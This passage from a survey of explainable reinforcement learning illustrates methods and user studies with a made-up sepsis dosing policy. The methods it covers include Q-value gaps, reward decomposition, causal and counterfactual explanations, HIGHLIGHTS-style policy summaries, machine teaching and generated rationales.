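Each of the four rows correctly answers a different question. A doctor who already knows the pressure is low, and is choosing between fluid and a vasopressor, needs the third row. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites work showing that, without sufficiently specific assumptions, a large positive score from the usual methods does not establish that an input is important to the output. At the very least, a chart of scores should state the baseline in words the doctor can check, such as "compared with a patient who has low pressure but no fluid overload".

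## Explaining why one action was chosen over another

When a doctor asks "why a vasopressor and not fluid?", the natural first step is to compare the Q-values of the two actions, because input scores can't explain why one was chosen over the other.

### What a gap between Q-values means

For the made-up patient with low blood pressure and too much fluid, the vasopressor scores 70 and fluid scores 20. The 50-point gap is the policy's estimate of the loss from one wrong dose, and it is easy to read more into it than that.

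The size of the gap depends on the units of the reward. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, the gap would be 500 and the policy would recommend the same treatments. The gap also doesn't measure confidence, since it may be estimated from five past patients or five thousand.

A small gap between Q-values can mean that a mistake is easy to undo. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2022), in *Why? Why not? When?*, describe a simulated taxi that loses one point for every step it takes. If it drives away from its passenger and straight back, it loses two points, so the Q-values of the right and wrong directions are very close. But a taxi that made this mistake at every step would never reach the passenger. The 4-point gap between waiting and giving fluid to stable patients could add up in the same way.

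A large Q-value gap doesn't show that the policy is doing well, because one action can be far better than another when both are poor. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) compares ways of picking out an agent's best runs to show to people. In a task where the agent swings up a jointed arm, selecting runs by Q-value gaps alone led to one that the agent could have finished sooner by acting differently.

### Splitting the Q-value by kind of reward

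Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, look for the reason behind a gap by dividing the reward into kinds that people can recognise. The algorithm learns a separate Q-value for each kind, c, and these add up to the ordinary Q-value:

Q(s, a) = sum over all c of Q_c(s, a)

The policy still takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that the made-up reward has two parts, one for restoring blood pressure and one for harm from excess fluid. For the overloaded patient with low pressure, the Q-values might divide like this:

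| | Restoring pressure | Fluid harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 74 | −4 | 70 |
| Fluid | 75 | −55 | 20 |
| Difference | −1 | +51 | +50 |

The policy recommends the vasopressor because it avoids 51 points of harm, even though fluid scores slightly higher on blood pressure. Without this explanation, a doctor might well assume that the policy chose the vasopressor because it raises blood pressure better. With it, the doctor also knows to check whether the patient is overloaded, since the case for the vasopressor disappears if not.

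With two kinds of reward, people can read the whole table. The reward for a complicated video game can have more than ten parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a smallest sufficient set of reasons:

1. Add up all the disadvantages of the chosen action.
2. Take its advantages, largest first, until they outweigh that total.
3. Set aside the smallest advantage taken in step 2 and add up the rest. Then take the disadvantages, largest first, until they outweigh this sum. They show why the explanation needs every advantage it lists.

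For the overloaded patient, avoided harm alone outweighs the 1-point disadvantage. Suppose that another choice had advantages of 30, 12 and 5 and disadvantages of 33 and 2. The disadvantages total 35, so it takes the advantages of 30 and 12 to outweigh them. Without the 12, the disadvantage of 33 alone would outweigh the 30. The explanation is therefore +30, +12 and −33, and the reader can ignore the 5 and the 2.

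The separate Q-values are easy to learn incorrectly. An earlier method trained each one as if its own kind of reward were the only one that mattered. When Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it on a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure, the agent reached the square below the treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out instead of stepping up to collect it. The earlier method had calculated the Q-value for gold as if the agent would fetch gold next, which it never did. Their method updates every separate Q-value on the assumption that the next action will be the one with the highest total. They prove that this gives the right values when the problem is small enough for a table of states and actions.

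The split also revealed faults that a single number had hidden. In a moon-landing task, a lander close to the ground chose its engines almost entirely to earn extra rewards that guide training, such as one for approaching the pad, and avoiding a crash hardly affected the choice. With the earlier method, some penalties had large positive Q-values, which must be wrong because a penalty can't add reward. A hospital could check for the same error, since a positive Q-value for fluid harm would mean that something had gone wrong in training.

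Decomposing the reward doesn't help if the reward has only one part. The AI Clinician, for example, is rewarded only for survival, so a chart decomposing its advice would have a single bar.

### What non-experts learned from the bars

Those demonstrations were for specialists. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward decomposition on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken a course in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game, where it chose which of four parts of the map to attack. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted its choice, then saw what it did, along with either bars for six kinds of reward, saliency maps, both, or neither. Afterwards, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers graded their answers.

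People who saw both bars and maps gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. Bars alone did not produce a significant improvement. As a group, people who saw bars, with or without maps, outperformed those who didn't, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the bars from the effect of combining them with maps.

The bars did help eight participants notice that the agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. Nobody without the bars noticed this. The predictions were wrong because the agent had sometimes acted at random during training and hit its own side, and its Q-values still reflected those accidents after the random actions had stopped. A hospital committee could use similar bars to look for predicted harms that make no sense.

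The bars were disappointing as a way of learning to predict the agent. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. At three of these, people with both kinds of explanation predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. Some people with both complained that there was too much to take in, and their group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. On a busy ward, comparing two treatments the doctor has asked about is probably more useful than showing bars for every treatment.

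### Following an action through to its goal

Reward decomposition shows what a policy trades off, but not how an action leads to its reward. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, add this with a graph of causes and effects. Their main example is an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Building supply depots supports a larger army, which can destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings. The method has four steps:

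1. A person draws the graph. Each arrow runs from one quantity to another that it affects, and carries the name of the action that produces the effect.
2. While the agent trains, the algorithm uses its experience to fit an equation for each effect, such as how the number of depots changes when the agent builds one.
3. To answer "why this action?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the goal. It reports the immediate effect and the last causes before the reward, and leaves out the steps between.
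4. To answer "why not that action?", it follows the other action's path as well and reports only what differs.

Suppose someone asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent had one depot, and the equations gave three as the desirable number. The answer is that the agent needs more depots, because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

A graph for the dosing policy might have one path from fluid to blood pressure to survival, and another from fluid to the lungs to survival. If the person who drew it forgot the path through the lungs, no explanation could include the harm that determined the choice. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that needing a hand-drawn graph is a weakness. Saulières lists five works that explain actions with causal models. Two are by Madumal's team and use hand-drawn graphs, including the follow-up *Distal Explanations for Model-free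 Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The other three learn the graph from data, which avoids missing arrows only if the data reveal them.

Madumal and colleagues checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. The simplest kind of equation predicted it correctly 95% of the time in StarCraft but only 57% of the time for a walking robot, whose actions vary continuously.

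They then showed 120 people five short clips of the StarCraft agent. Participants could ask why or why not about any action, and the answers depended on their group. In eight further clips, they predicted what the agent would do next, with two points for a right answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer:

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
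| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The basic causal chain was significantly better than both no explanation and the list of variables. The gain is modest, given that someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8. Participants who saw causal chains found the explanations more complete and satisfying than those who saw lists of variables, but they did not trust the agent significantly more.

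### What would have had to be different

A counterfactual state can also answer "why not fluid?" without an account of causes. It is a situation close to the real one in which the policy would have acted differently. For the overloaded patient, the answer is "without the overload, the policy would have given fluid." The doctor has to name the alternative, because "why not wait?" has a different answer, "with normal blood pressure, the policy would have waited."

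Mishra and colleagues use this idea in PolicyExplainer, an interface for people who know little about reinforcement learning. It first fits a decision tree large enough to match the policy in at least 99% of states, then uses the tree to answer three kinds of question:

| Question | What PolicyExplainer looks up | Answer for the dosing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Why a vasopressor? | The tests that lead to this patient's leaf | Pressure is low and the patient is overloaded |
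| Why not fluid? | The same tests, beside those for the most similar state in which the policy gives fluid | Fluid is for low pressure without overload |
| When does the policy give a vasopressor? | The tests for the three leaves that cover the most states with this action | When pressure is low and the patient is overloaded |

All three answers give conditions, not reasons. In one of Mishra and colleagues' examples, a robot has room for two boxes but carries only one at a time because its developers trained it to be cautious. When a user asks why it didn't pick up a second box, PolicyExplainer shows that the robot picks up boxes only when it is empty. The user can then predict the robot's behavior correctly without knowing the reason for it. Reward decomposition might reveal the reason if the caution came from a separate penalty.

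PolicyExplainer finds the most similar state by the straight-line distance between two lists of measurements, so a measurement with large numbers, such as a count of blood cells, can outweigh all the others unless developers rescale it.

Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer with an older system that answers in text. They studied explanations of the taxi's behaviour and reported when they thought they understood:

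| Question | PolicyExplainer | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 40 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Why not? | 59 seconds | 87 seconds |
| When? | 56 seconds | 56 seconds |

The times for text understate the difference because they exclude several trials in which participants gave up. Participants interpreted every explanation correctly in the trials they finished, and they rated PolicyExplainer much easier to understand. The text system is a weak baseline because it lists every condition that applies.

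Three HIV researchers also examined a simulated policy for choosing HIV drugs, while one of the developers operated the interface. They interpreted its explanations correctly, and one said that asking "why not?" made them consider other possibilities. Another expert suggested replacing the Q-values with a measure of confidence, which a gap between Q-values can't provide.

When the state is a picture, there is no list of measurements to compare, so researchers usually train a neural network to generate an alternative picture. Saulières shows how this can go wrong with an example from the game Ms. Pac-Man, where the question was why the agent moved right and not left. An early method generated a scene without Ms. Pac-Man. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) generated a more convincing scene, with the character in a safe position on the left.

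A believable alternative may still be useless if nobody can bring it about. A doctor can't act on "if the patient were twenty years younger", but might respond to "if the patient had less fluid" by giving a diuretic. *RACCER* (2023) looks for alternative states that the agent could reach through its own actions. In its user study, people who saw these alternatives predicted the agent's actions correctly 76% of the time, compared with 71% for people who saw pictures from the *GANterfactual-RL* method. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of policies only in simplified settings such as grids and Atari games. PolicyExplainer's HIV example is a little more realistic, but it is also a simulation.

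### What would have happened instead

Doctors may care more about how a different treatment would affect their patient than about a hypothetical different patient. A counterfactual future estimates this effect using a world model, a program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The method applies the alternative treatment in the model, lets the policy choose every later action, and shows the predicted future beside the one predicted for the policy's original choice.

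A single predicted future can easily mislead, because the 20 points for fluid are an average over many possible outcomes. Some overloaded patients will recover after receiving fluid, and a doctor who saw only one of those cases would think the policy was wrong. Showing several futures, or the range of outcomes, is safer.

When the doctor asks "Why not fluid?", they may also mean "why not fluid until tomorrow?", but the Q-value of 20 covers only a single dose. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets people ask about an action that continues for a set period, or about a completely different policy. It simulates each alternative and can compare the results by type of reward.

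Every error in the model carries over into the explanation. If a model predicts each four-hour step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it predicts all eighteen steps in three days correctly is about 40% (0.95¹⁸).

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues combine predicted futures with something like reward decomposition. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a robot that takes a long way round to avoid some stairs. Their method works like this:

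1. Developers list the sources of reward, such as the goal and the stairs.
2. While the policy trains, a separate model for each source learns how strongly that source affects each state and action. They call these models influence predictors.
3. A user asks why the robot didn't go up. A simulator produces one future in which the robot follows its policy and another in which it goes up first.
4. The program averages each influence predictor over both futures and keeps the ones that clearly differ.
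5. A template turns the result into a sentence: going up would take the robot close to the stairs, and going down is safer.

An influence predictor learns from the size of a reward and ignores its sign:

U(s, a) = average of [ |r| + γ · highest U(s′, a′) ]

where r is the reward from that source alone. The word "highest" causes a problem similar to the one that Juozapaitis and colleagues found in the earlier method. It means that the predictor for the stairs assumes a robot that heads for the stairs. The result measures how near the danger is, not how much harm to expect under the actual policy. A predictor for fluid harm could be high for any patient who is one careless dose away from overload, even if the policy would never give that dose.

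Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well the predictors reflect the policy by adding the positive influences, subtracting the negative ones and choosing the action with the highest result. The chosen action matched the agent's 72% of the time on a simple grid, and 83% of the time in places where the influences were stronger.

They ran two online studies. In the first, 81 people watched an agent cross a grid with coloured obstacles, some of them dangerous, and learned from its behaviour and the explanations. The researchers counted how many people then predicted its route correctly both times:

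| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 86% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 67% |
| Map of the value of each square | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference from no explanation was statistically significant. The Experiential Explanations also named the dangerous obstacles, which was most of what people needed to make the predictions.

The second study had 96 participants and used a more complex game, similar to Minecraft. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that nobody could rely on experience or common sense. Of the people who saw Experiential Explanations, 72% correctly predicted the agent's next choice, compared with 28% of those who saw values and 34% of those who saw no explanation. The explanation again listed the agent's next priorities, so some people may have found the answer there without understanding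 much else. One participant said that the descriptions covered what the agent was doing but not necessarily why. Experiential Explanations did not get the highest trust ratings in either study.

### Working back to what the agent needed

A model of the world can also run backwards. Most people who use a robot can't retrain it, but they can move things around it. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, therefore generate a picture of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to do what the user wanted. They use two models:

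1. The user names the action they expected.
2. The forward model predicts the state that this action would have led to.
3. The reverse model starts from that state and the action, and predicts the state that should have come before.
4. The user compares this picture with what was really there.

The reverse model trains on the same experience as the forward model, but in reverse order. It learns which states came before each action in the agent's history. These are usually states in which the agent chose that action, but the four steps do not guarantee this. Developers could check by giving the generated state to the policy and seeing which action it chooses.

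In the user study, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee from odd recipes in a simulated kitchen. In each of four scenarios, somebody had removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it, from 16 possible combinations. All of them saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw what the agent needed at each of those moments:

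| Change | With generated pictures | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

People who saw the generated pictures also reported more trust and less mental effort, and took no longer. The differences are large, but the task suited the method unusually well. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, so that it would fail when something did. A picture of what the agent needed was therefore close to a picture of the original kitchen, and people could compare it with the changed kitchen to see what was different. An ordinary photograph of the original kitchen might have helped just as much. The study also didn't test whether people could use the explanation to get the coffee made.

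Singh and colleagues point out that the reverse model depends on what the agent experienced in training and may be unreliable in situations very different from those. World models also tend to lose details that don't matter to the policy, and a user may ask about those details.

### Why patient records make this harder

Researchers can restart a game and try the other action, but they can't do this with a patient. Any estimate of what another treatment would have done comes from other patients who received it, and doctors had reasons for giving it to those patients that may not apply to this one.

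Suppose that the made-up Q-values of 20 and 70 are correct, and that they are averages over two equally common groups:

| Overload | Return after fluid | Return after vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60 | 80 |
| Severe | −20 | 60 |
| Average | 20 | 70 |

Doctors at the bedside can see how severe the overload is, but the record contains only the word "overloaded". If they gave fluid to everyone with mild overload and a vasopressor to everyone with severe overload, the recorded average would be 60 for both treatments. The true gap of 50 would not show in the records, and a model trained on them would predict that fluid would have done just as well. Collecting more records of the same kind would not correct this.

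Small patient numbers add to the uncertainty. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, one more death among ten patients lowers their average return by 20 points. Among five patients, it lowers the average by 40, and the AI Clinician's developers included transitions that occurred as few as five times. The treatments that doctors ask about may be the ones with the fewest cases. In the sepsis records that Tan and colleagues used, clinicians mostly chose low-intensity treatments however ill the patient was, so there is little evidence about what stronger treatment would have done. Tan and colleagues describe their comparisons of outcomes as observational, not causal.

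The further ahead a model predicts outcomes under the policy, the fewer patients there are whose treatment matched the policy for the whole period. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, independently at each decision, only one patient in 64 would have received its treatment for a full day of six decisions. Without enough full matches, the model has to combine parts of different patients' stays.

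Even a large randomised trial could show only that fluid is worse on average for patients like this one, not that this patient would have died if given fluid. An explanation for a doctor should therefore not claim that fluid would have caused lung failure. It could instead say how many similar patients received fluid and how they fared, and add that their doctors may have chosen fluid for reasons missing from the record.

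## Teaching a policy through selected examples of its behaviour

A hospital committee can't learn what a policy will do for the next thousand patients from an explanation of why one patient should get a vasopressor. A list of rules might help, but a network that uses dozens of measurements may be impossible to summarise in a short list. Another option is to let people watch the policy make decisions. Watching every decision would take too long, and many would be routine. In the made-up dosing policy, seven decisions in ten are to leave a stable patient alone.

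A policy summary is a small set of example situations and actions that shows how the policy behaves overall. Saulières lists 29 works that summarise policies, 13 of which use short sequences of states and actions.

### Showing the decisions that matter most

An early and widely used method comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. The method, also called HIGHLIGHTS, scores each state as VIPER does, by its highest Q-value minus its lowest, and uses the scores to collect video clips:

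1. Run the policy in a simulator and score every state it reaches.
2. When a state scores higher than the least important one in the summary, cut a clip around it and drop the least important clip. (Until the summary is full, every state qualifies.)
3. Wait a while before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap.
4. After a set number of runs, show the clips that remain.

Amir and Amir kept five clips from 50 runs. Each clip had 40 states, ten of them after the important state, so viewers could see what led up to the decision and what followed.

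In the made-up dosing policy, the scores are again 6 for stable patients, 14 for dry patients with low pressure, 50 for overloaded patients with low pressure, and 25 for overloaded patients with normal pressure. A summary of two different states would therefore show only overloaded patients, who account for 10% of decisions. Viewers would see the policy give a vasopressor once and wait once, but never give fluid, which it does in a fifth of all decisions. The actual summary could be even narrower, because the method can choose overloaded patients with low pressure for both examples.

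Amir and Amir's second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, adds diversity by comparing each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary. Suppose the summary holds two patients with low pressure, one dry and one overloaded, and the program then encounters an overloaded patient with normal pressure. The original version would replace the dry patient, who scores 14, with the new one, who scores 25. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new patient with the other overloaded patient, who scores 50, and changes nothing, so viewers still see the policy give fluid. But the result depends on the order in which patients appear. If the two overloaded patients had filled the summary first, a dry patient would have needed a score above 50 to get in.

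Adding an action that no sensible policy would take can also change the ranking. Suppose the designers added a massive overdose worth −100 in every state. The scores would become 190 for stable patients, 180 for dry patients, 170 for overloaded patients with low pressure and 185 for overloaded patients with normal pressure. Stable patients would look most important, and overloaded patients with low pressure would fall from first to last, although the policy would treat every patient the same way as before. Using the gap between the best and second-best actions avoids this problem. The gaps for the four groups, in the same order, are 4, 8, 25 and 7, so a two-state summary would show both drugs.

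A more serious weakness is that the Q-values come from the policy itself. If the policy had wrongly learned that all three actions were worth about 70 to an overloaded patient with low pressure, that state would score close to zero. The summary would then leave out the patients for whom the policy was most dangerous.

### Whether the clips help people judge an agent

Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned a ten-cent bonus each time they picked the better agent.

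In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and clips from the start of play. The odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled people when they compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were three times as high with the original version of HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and five times as high with the diverse version. The diverse version did significantly better than the original only when people compared the two weaker agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart.

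People's confidence did not reliably reflect how well they chose. In the first experiment, they compared the middle and best agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out.

These results show that clips can help people choose between agents, but Amir and Amir left for later work the question of whether clips help viewers predict what an agent will do next. Other researchers have since combined clips with saliency maps and reward bars. The method also needs a simulator. Without one, a hospital could score the states in its records and show what the policy would recommend in each, but the rest of the clip would show the results of the doctors' actions, not the policy's.

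### Choosing examples for a particular learner

HIGHLIGHTS makes no assumption about how viewers learn from the clips. Machine teaching starts from such an assumption and looks for the examples that would teach that learner best. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem as

choose the k examples T that maximise similarity( policy that learner M infers from T, actual policy )

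Researchers have considered two kinds of learner. One infers a goal from the examples, a process called inverse reinforcement learning, and then works out what an agent with that goal would do. The other copies the action from the most similar example without inferring a goal.

The choice of learner matters a great deal in the made-up policy. Suppose that someone sees two examples and copies whichever is closer, judging by blood pressure and fluid overload:

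| Examples shown | Decisions predicted correctly | Loss per decision if the learner treated patients this way |
|---|---|---|
| Stable; low pressure and dry | 92% | 4.0 |
| Both kinds of overloaded patient | 80% | 1.6 |
| Low pressure and dry; low pressure and overloaded | 28% | 2.9 |

The last pair shows both drugs but never shows the policy waiting, so a learner who copies the examples would give every patient a drug. A learner who inferred from the same pair that the policy treats low blood pressure and chooses the drug by fluid status would predict every decision correctly.

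Lage and colleagues tested this with 147 people in two settings. One simulated HIV treatment with six blood measurements and two drugs, whose names the researchers disguised. The other was a grid of coloured tiles that an agent crosses. Each participant studied a summary designed for one kind of learner and then predicted nine further actions.

In the HIV setting, people who saw examples chosen for copying got 45% right, compared with 33% for those who saw examples chosen for inferring a goal. Guessing would give 25%. This fits the participants' own accounts, as 78% said they compared cases and only one person described working out a goal. On the grid, the two summaries did about equally well (38% and 37%). More people there described inferring a goal (27%) than copying (15%), and those who inferred a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for those who copied. But this comparison covers only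 31 people, who chose their own approach, so the approach may not have caused the difference.

Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy the examples they see when a subject is unfamiliar. If so, intensive care doctors and hospital managers may need different examples of the same policy. Even with the better HIV summary, people were wrong more than half the time, so a dozen examples did not teach them the policy well.

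### Examples of rising difficulty

Most later work assumes that the learner infers the goal. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) uses a delivery robot that loses points for every step and for entering mud. People know this, but they don't know the size of each penalty. If the robot takes two extra steps to go round a patch of mud, they can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. An example is more informative if it rules out more of the possible rewards. The same measure indicates how hard it is to predict what the robot will do in a situation, because if only a few possible rewards would lead to its choice, people must know the reward precisely to predict it.

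Teachers usually start with easy examples, so Lee and colleagues sorted theirs by this measure and showed them from least to most informative. They found no strong benefit from the order, but choosing examples that were visually simple and followed a pattern did help on difficult tests. For instance, two successive examples might be identical except for one new patch of mud, which makes the robot change its route. For a dosing policy, the equivalent would be two patients with the same low blood pressure, only one of whom is overloaded with fluid.

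A follow-up took account of what people already expect. Someone who has seen the robot avoid mud may think it always will. The robot's mud penalty equals three steps, so it drives straight through when the detour would take four, and this is a good next example because it contradicts the expectation. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared examples chosen this way with their earlier method. The study had 216 participants, who learned three policies and predicted the best route in new situations:

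| Test difficulty | Examples that contradict expectations | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 83% | 90% |
| High | 44% | 37% |

Overall performance did not differ significantly, and the surprising examples took more mental effort. Gradually introducing the kinds of reward made no difference either, perhaps because there were only three. Lee and colleagues think the first few examples may have been too far from what people expected. A developer could therefore begin with ordinary cases and show the surprising ones only to people who have understood those.

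### Learning from wrong examples

Mathematics teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong answer and ask them to correct it. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried this with 39 people learning how two simulated agents move around a grid. In the practice questions, one group predicted the agent's route, and a second group also explained their reasoning. A third group saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and gave the correct route. The wrong routes were mistakes that participants in an earlier study often made, such as cutting through mud when going round it carried a smaller penalty.

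Everyone took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 people returned one or two days later for a second test. The groups did not differ significantly on either test. Narayan still suggests in the abstract that wrong examples and self-explanation improve memory of the policy, because both of those groups improved slightly between the tests while the group that only predicted routes got worse. With only 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, this trend could easily be chance. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

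The written explanations are more useful. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 reasoned mostly about rewards and costs, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. Lage and colleagues found the reverse for HIV treatment. The contrast suggests that people look for a goal when they can see what might be worth pursuing or avoiding.

### Showing whether an update has improved a policy

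When developers retrain a policy, somebody has to decide whether the new version is better. Separate summaries of the old and new versions may not help if both behave alike in the states shown. Amir and Amir suggested showing states in which the agents act differently, but Saulières found that only two of the 29 works compare policies.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested the idea with 280 people. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a small board, and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The system then proposed a different ready-made policy that agreed better with their corrections. This happened five times. One group received only a notice of each update, which took effect automatically. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One of these groups saw the policies on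 the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

The board with the largest difference was most useful when an update had made the agent worse. People who saw it chose the better policy 72.7% of the time, judged by average performance over 18 boards. Those who saw the board they had corrected did so only 42.0% of the time, worse than guessing. Most of them accepted a harmful update, even though the researchers had warned that updates could do harm. The board they had corrected was better for judging whether a helpful update had improved play on that same board (89.8% against 77.7%).

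Both groups were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference. At the end, participants could let the agent play for a bonus or play for it themselves. Those who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who didn't, but only in the largest-difference group.

Finding the most revealing board was easy because the researchers knew the true reward and could score both policies exactly. A hospital would have only estimates. The largest difference can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose a hospital replaces the fluid rule (fluid for everyone with low pressure) with the vasopressor rule (a vasopressor for all of them). The rules differ most for overloaded patients, where the vasopressor scores 50 points more, and the vasopressor rule is indeed better overall. But if overloaded patients with low pressure made up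 2% of decisions instead of 8%, and dry ones 26% instead of 20%, the average losses would be

fluid rule: 0.02 × 50 = 1.0

vasopressor rule: 0.26 × 8 = 2.1

The demonstration would look exactly the same, and the new rule would be worse.

### Summarising a team of agents

Clips are harder to follow when several agents work at once, each seeing only what is nearby. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, replace them with a diagram of who did what, and in which order. For a team of rescue robots, the method works like this:

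1. List the tasks each robot completed, in order.
2. Draw one box for each task and label it with the robots that completed it. A box with two labels shows cooperation.
3. Draw an arrow from each task to the next one on the same robot's list.
4. Remove any arrow that the others already imply.

If no chain of arrows connects two tasks, the diagram does not specify their order. The diagrams can also be used to answer questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it, and what they do next. An answer might be that task A must come before task C, and that task B may also need to come before it.

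In the first of two studies, 20 people answered questions about a team's plans using either these summaries or a separate flowchart for each robot. They got an average of 4.25 out of 6 right with the summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts. They rated the summaries as more complete, but not significantly easier to understand or more satisfying. In the second study, 21 people used the written answers to predict what the robots would do. For all three types of question, they made significantly more correct predictions with these answers than with the older kind, and they rated the new answers higher on every scale.

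The comparison was easy to win because Boggess and colleagues had no existing method for such teams to test against. They had to adapt methods for single agents, which can't show cooperation directly. The new method also works poorly for large teams. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answers to "when" questions contained 153 conditions that may apply and none that must apply. With nine rescue robots, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so none was typical.

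### How selection can flatter a policy or make it look worse

The rule for selecting examples can change the impression a summary gives of an agent. *Know your Trajectory* ranks whole runs of a moon-landing agent, taken from throughout its training. The five runs with the largest average Q-value gaps earned 117 points on average, and all of them ran until the time limit. When the researchers multiplied each gap by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal, the top five runs averaged 207 points and took about a third of the time. The second rule is better for finding successful landings, which was the aim, but a committee that took those five runs as typical would overestimate the agent.

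HIGHLIGHTS can make a policy look worse than it is because it selects situations where the choice of action matters a lot. In the made-up policy, the two overloaded states have an average predicted return of 77.5, compared with 86.3 across all decisions. Vasopressors also appear in half of the examples, although the policy gives them in only 8% of decisions. A developer who wanted to impress the committee could show only stable patients, who have a predicted return of 90, but the choice of action hardly matters for them.

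Viewers can't correct for this unless someone tells them how common each situation is. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes based their choice on a single event, such as Pac-Man almost getting cornered, and recommended that summaries convey how likely each state is. For the dosing policy, a caption could read "overloaded, low pressure: about 1 decision in 12". The developers could also choose the selection rule before looking at any examples, tell the committee what it is, and add a few random cases. Most of the random cases would show the policy deciding to wait while the patient is stable, as it does most of the time.

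## Writing explanations in everyday language

A caption such as "overloaded, low pressure: about 1 decision in 12" gives one fact about a policy. Most doctors and patients need more, and a short paragraph is easier for them to read than a decision tree or a chart of scores. But a fluent paragraph can mislead, because it reads just as well when nothing in the policy supports it. Its reliability depends mainly on the information used to write it.

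### Filling in a template

A template is a sentence with gaps, which a program fills with values from the policy. A template might read, "The policy recommends [action], which scores [highest Q-value]. The next best option, [action], scores [Q-value]." Developers can trace every number to its source, so errors in the text come only from the policy or the template. However, *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) points out that fixed templates make interactions rigid. For example, a doctor gets no answer to a question that the developers did not foresee.

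A template that only prints numbers can also impress people who don't understand them. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study in which participants saw an agent's Q-values without knowing what the numbers meant. People with and without a background in AI had unwarranted faith in the numbers, and some of those without an AI background thought the agent was intelligent because they couldn't understand them. The template should therefore explain the unit, for instance "points of expected return, if later treatment also follows the policy".

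### Learning from people who think aloud

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, took a different approach and trained a neural network to explain an agent's moves as a person would. They used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river full of floating logs. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, repeated this with more data:

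1. Sixty people played the game, which paused for ten seconds after each move so that they could explain the move aloud.
2. Software transcribed their explanations, and the players corrected the transcripts.
3. The network learned from more than 2,000 examples to turn a board position and a move into a sentence, such as one about moving right to avoid cars.

People like these sentences, which the researchers call rationales. In the 2017 study, 53 people watched three robots make identical moves. They were most satisfied with the robot that gave rationales, less so with the one that only announced its moves, and least with the one that displayed numerical values. One participant wrote that the first robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

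But the network receives no information about why the policy chose a move. Two policies with different rewards would get the same rationale whenever they made the same move in the same position. The researchers describe rationales as a fast way to communicate with people working beside an agent, and acknowledge that more accurate explanations may also be needed.

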